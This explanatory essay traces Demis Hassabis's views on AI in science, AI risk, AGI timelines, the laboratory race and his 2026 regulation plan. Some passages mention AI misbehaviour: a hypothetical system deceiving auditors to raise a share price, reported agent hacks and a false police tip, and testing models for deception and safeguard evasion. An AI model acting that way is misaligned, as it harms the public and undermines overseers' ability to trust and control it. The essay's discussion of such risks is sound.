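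Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but it is hard to think of a mathematical result that would better meet Hassabis's 2019 standard. It is less clear whether it helped people "understand the world". The day after the release, Romero (2026) pointed out in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of code and had no version a person could read. Alpöge's attempt at one had passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". He expected mathematicians to simplify the argument massively, but until they do, they know that the hypothesis is true without really knowing why.

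### What AI has changed in ordinary research

Few scientists work on problems like the Riemann hypothesis. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK about their daily work. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

In the same survey, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. About 41% had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

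These averages hide large differences between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but Hall explained in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that biologists have to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out whether a prediction about its function is right. Automated laboratories could help, but James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The need for lab tests probably explains much of why AI has moved faster in mathematics than in medicine. It is also a problem for Hassabis's energy plan, because someone has to make and test each promising battery material.

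Google and Google DeepMind produced the study with MIT FutureTech, a research group, and Manyika co-wrote it. The study drew partly on 15 million interactions with Google's own AI, Gemini. The team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. The figures for hours saved are the scientists' own estimates and deserve the most caution. The growing backlogs are easier to believe, because Google had little to gain from reporting them.

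Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that his team had not measured the quality of the additional hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. Nearly half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, even though most thought it was making their fields more ambitious. A preference for safe projects is close to the opposite of what Hassabis had in mind. He hoped AI would improve scientists' work as it had improved the play of Go players, who learned from moves that looked wrong to them.

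### Who asks the question?

In early 2026, before the Riemann proof, Hassabis told Manyika that scientists should think of AI as a tool "for the next decade or so". People would come up with the hypotheses, and AI might make scientists ten or a hundred times more efficient. After that, AI systems might become more like collaborators. In mathematics that forecast already looks too slow, since Alpöge was describing a collaborator within the year.

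But the proof does not refute Hassabis's second point. He said that solving a hard problem was impressive, but that coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis was much harder, and that AI could not yet do it. He repeated in June, at the Royal Society discussion, that choosing the right problem is harder than solving it and beyond current systems. By August he had stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and had become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*.

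Some evidence suggests that AI already influences which questions scientists ask. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when developing a specific research question they usually brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. All three researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but the pattern is plausible because suggesting many directions is much easier than recognising which one deserves years of work. It also fits Hassabis's view fairly well.

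Hassabis suggested testing for the harder ability by training an AI system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. When he spoke to Manyika, he thought the answer was "clearly no". Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count as passing, because Riemann had already asked the question.

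## What did he say about the dangers, and how have his views changed?

BBC Radio 4's description gives the dangers of AI one sentence, which is that many people fear both its "supreme intelligence" and its "stupidity".

One fear is that AI systems will be stupid and make mistakes no person would make. For example, a hospital might train a neural network to recognise cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors tend to put a ruler beside the moles that worry them, so the network may learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer and miss a dangerous mole photographed without one. The other fear is that a supremely intelligent system will pursue its goal too well. A company might tell such a system to raise the share price, and the easiest way might be to deceive the auditors. If the system plans much better than the people in charge, they may not notice the deception until it is too late to stop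 the system.

The two fears are more alike than they seem, because in both cases people trained or instructed the system to do something slightly different from what they wanted. The mole classifier can only get its own task wrong, whereas the second system could do harm well beyond the company that started it.

### What worried him in 2019

There is no text of Hassabis's on-air reply, but he told Fry in DeepMind's September 2019 interview that he was very optimistic, provided people built AI in the right way and used it for everyone's benefit. He associated the problem of giving a system the right goals and values with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI. Shane Legg led the DeepMind team that worked on this problem. Hassabis thought it needed a lot more research, which he expected over the next decade or two.

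Fry then asked about people who would misuse AI however careful DeepMind was. Hassabis said the systems of 2019 could play Go but were no use for anything very dangerous, so there was still time to agree on principles. He was more concerned about what DeepMind published, because someone else could use a good algorithm in a way the company would never have accepted. Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?*, reported Hassabis saying in a British Museum lecture that DeepMind might one day have to decide case by case what to publish. In 2019 he still treated this as an open question and announced no limits on publication.

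He also wanted to understand the systems better. One DeepMind project, called virtual brain analytics, borrowed its approach from brain scanning. Neuroscientists scan volunteers during a task to see which parts of the brain become active, and the project looked for the equivalent in neural networks. A network is easier to study than a brain in one way, because researchers can record every unit exactly and switch any of them off to see what changes. But it is hard to work out what the activity of millions of units means.

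In 2019, Hassabis hoped for a much better understanding of AI within a few years, and perhaps for mathematical proofs of how to keep a system within set limits. But in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology".

His model for regulation was biology, where scientists, regulators and the public had spent decades agreeing on rules for work on viruses, embryos and, more recently, CRISPR gene editing. The best-known example, which he didn't mention, is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. They had paused the riskiest experiments until then.

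The comparison is a bit generous to AI. Most of those biologists worked on public grants, and a funder could cut off anyone who broke the rules. The leading AI laboratories are companies competing for customers. Even biologists haven't always followed their rules. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos.

### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

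Hassabis told Fry that DeepMind had committed not to work on military or surveillance applications, because it thought they would be bad for society. Part of this commitment dated from before the sale to Google. At the 2015 lecture, according to Bell, an audience member accused Hassabis of taking "the Yankee dollar". He replied that senior people at Google had liked the idea of an ethics committee, and that DeepMind had already ruled out military and intelligence uses.

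Google published a similar list in 2018, ruling out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the list in February 2025. In its revised principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer named any use it would refuse. Hassabis and James Manyika announced the change in a company blog post, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on it, including for national security.

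This is the closest he has come to plainly reversing his position. A serious defence is that a democracy may need military AI if its enemies have it, but that was just as true in 2019, when he said that people shouldn't apply AI to these things at all. The episode also shows that a subsidiary's ethical promise lasts only as long as its parent company goes along with it.

### Does a laboratory have to lead to be heard?

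Fry asked whether other companies were following DeepMind on ethics and safety. Hassabis said DeepMind was only one company but could set an example. It had helped to create the Partnership on AI, a group in which companies discuss these issues, and had funded academics to study them independently. He also argued that DeepMind needed to be ahead technically to have influence on ethics, asking "why would anyone listen" to its views otherwise. He thought the same was true of countries and individuals.

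This has some merit. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had briefed the Trump administration, the heads of rival laboratories and European officials on a plan for regulation before he published it. Few academics could have got those meetings. People in a leading laboratory also see what new systems can do long before anyone outside.

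But Hassabis put it too strongly. Bostrom has never run an AI laboratory, yet Hassabis had just named him when explaining what DeepMind's safety team worked on.

A more serious problem is that every laboratory can reason this way. Suppose two laboratories each have a new system that they can release now or test for another six months. In invented scores, a laboratory gets 3 if it releases while its rival tests, 2 if both test, 1 if both release, and 0 if it tests while its rival releases. Releasing is better whether the rival tests (3 against 2) or releases (1 against 0). So both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A laboratory that thinks its ethical influence depends on being ahead has an extra reason to want to release while its rival is still testing.

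By 2026 Hassabis was describing the industry in just these terms. In McDowell's transcript, he told Jonathan Levin that the laboratories were in a prisoners' dilemma, because any that takes more time over safety gives an advantage to those that don't, and that this leads to a "race to the bottom". He said that if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with the best scientists criticising each other's ideas. AGI might have come ten years later, but the researchers could have spun off specialised systems like AlphaFold in the meantime, so people would still have benefited early.

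Hassabis said that chatbots had ended that possibility. The transformer, a type of neural network, learned language surprisingly well from text on the internet, and AI became a product that companies could improve with money and engineering. He also said he had worried for ten or fifteen years about a race.

This account, in which DeepMind did little to cause the race, seems too kind. AlphaGo did a lot to persuade other companies that AI was worth pursuing, and researchers at Google invented the transformer. In 2019 Hassabis told Fry that DeepMind's best protection against competitors was to keep innovating faster than they did. That is a normal strategy for a company, but it leads to a race if every company follows it.

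### From "many decades" to about 2030

His forecasts changed more than his other views. In the 2015 lecture, Hassabis put human-level AI "many decades away". He gave Fry no date in 2019. In January 2026, Kantrowitz quoted him in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* as saying that AGI was five to ten years off, or 2031 to 2036. He thought it would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, perhaps in getting systems to keep learning after training, remember only what matters, or plan further ahead.

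A few months later, he told Levin that AGI would arrive around 2030, give or take a year. (The machine-generated transcript reads "20, 30".) In his July essay, he wrote that it was "probably only a few short years away".

If "many decades" means at least three, his forecast moved from 2045 or later to about 2030 in eleven years. His July definition still required every cognitive ability the brain has, so he did not shorten the forecast by making the target easier. The change between January and June is harder to interpret. He told Levin that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using other software, had become really useful that year, and that several things he had expected later were coming together. But the two ranges meet at 2031, so he may have changed his mind less than it appears.

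The head of an AI company also has reasons to say that AGI is close, since the claim attracts money and staff. Hassabis himself complained to Kantrowitz about people who used AGI as "a marketing term for commercial gain". He told Levin that some of his peers were far too certain in public, perhaps partly because they were raising money.

The new date may leave less time for safety research than he expected in 2019. He thought then that the work on goals and values would take place over the next decade or two, ending between 2029 and 2039. If AGI arrives in 2030, researchers will have to finish near the early end of that range.

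### Extinction, and a sceptic on the same programme

At the 2015 lecture, someone asked about Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI could end the human race. Hassabis said he'd had a long chat with Hawking, who had seemed quite reassured by DeepMind's approach. He thought it was easy to get carried away with science fiction when the problems were "much more prosaic at the moment". But he wanted the debate to start straight away.

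He sounded much more worried in January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023) quoted him as advising against "moving fast and breaking things", an old Facebook motto. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He and Evan Davis also discussed extinction in a BBC Radio 4 interview that October.

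This seemingly big change of mind may mostly come from a change in his forecasts. In 2015 he was calm because he thought the frightening scenarios were many decades away. Once he no longer believed that, he had good reason to worry, even if his view of the danger itself had stayed the same.

Al-Khalili also interviewed a sceptic, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for the 300th episode of *The Life Scientific*. They spoke before an audience at the Royal Institution in London, where Wooldridge was about to give the 2023 Christmas Lectures. According to The Life Scientific's *Michael Wooldridge* (2024), a podcast listing, he believed that the most common fears about AI were "misplaced". According to the BBC's summary, the more pressing danger was overlooking harms already happening, such as electoral disinformation and deepfakes (realistic but fabricated recordings or images).

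One advantage of this view is that it doesn't depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A faked recording of a candidate can affect an election whether AGI arrives in 2030 or never. The view is also close to what Hassabis said in 2015, and to Al-Khalili's view in 2018 that we should worry about the people who control AI.

It is weaker as a reason to set aside the fear of losing control, because loss of control was also a present problem by 2026. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) described AI agents that had hacked into networks and a model that had sent the police a false tip about a homicide. The false tip fits both fears in the 2019 programme description, because the model was capable enough to contact the police but reported a killing that had not happened.

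### A plan for regulation

In 2019 Hassabis mentioned regulation to Fry as one of several safeguards. By the time he spoke to Levin, he thought some form of government involvement was urgent. But he thought ordinary regulation was too slow, because any rule written two years earlier would almost certainly be about the wrong thing. He wanted light, "fleet-footed" regulation, and on 14 July 2026 he published a plan for it.

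The plan was for a new American standards body, similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. It would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores highly enough on them counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from.
2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release. This is voluntary at first.
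3. The body tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can release it in the US.

Hassabis suggested updating the tests every three months or so. The laboratories would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model specifically to pass. Smaller models from universities and start-ups would be exempt. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

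Compulsory testing is a sensible answer to the prisoners' dilemma. In the example with two laboratories, neither could release without testing, so both would test and each would get a payoff of 2. If Hassabis's position helps to get the plan adopted, the plan is also the best argument for his view that a laboratory has to lead to be heard.

The plan has some gaps, though. The tests come just before release, by which time the developer may have been using the model internally for months. Hassabis listed self-improving AI among the dangers, and that would probably start inside a laboratory. He also told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous capabilities could be in open-source models that no government could control. A rule about the American market would do little to stop people elsewhere from downloading such a model, which is partly why he wanted the US body to lead to international standards.

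Industry would also provide most of the money. He wanted a majority of the board to be independent, which would help, but the body would still rely on the companies it was judging. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates American aviation.

### What he said in autumn 2026

That September, Amodei published a plan for slowing AI down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that he wanted leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Hassabis wrote that the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder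 backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

A few days later, Hassabis attended a meeting of about 30 executives, officials and researchers that King Charles had called at Dumfries House in Scotland. The King told them people wanted reassurance that humanity would not lose control of its destiny. Stan (2026) reported in *We will not lose control of our destiny* that the executives made no public commitments and that Hassabis again said AGI was a few years away.

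In Dublin on 14 October, he called the year's hacks by AI agents "early warning shots". The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported that he thought AI systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but that larger incidents could come within a year or two if security didn't catch up. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported that he also called for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities.

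On 1 December he backed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human instruction. Hassabis called regulation very important, according to *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that human oversight and regularly updated safety standards were necessary to prevent harm and to get the full benefit of AI.

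In these remarks, as reported, Hassabis did not commit Google to slowing down by itself. If he is right about the prisoners' dilemma, a company that slowed down alone would mostly give its lead to the others.
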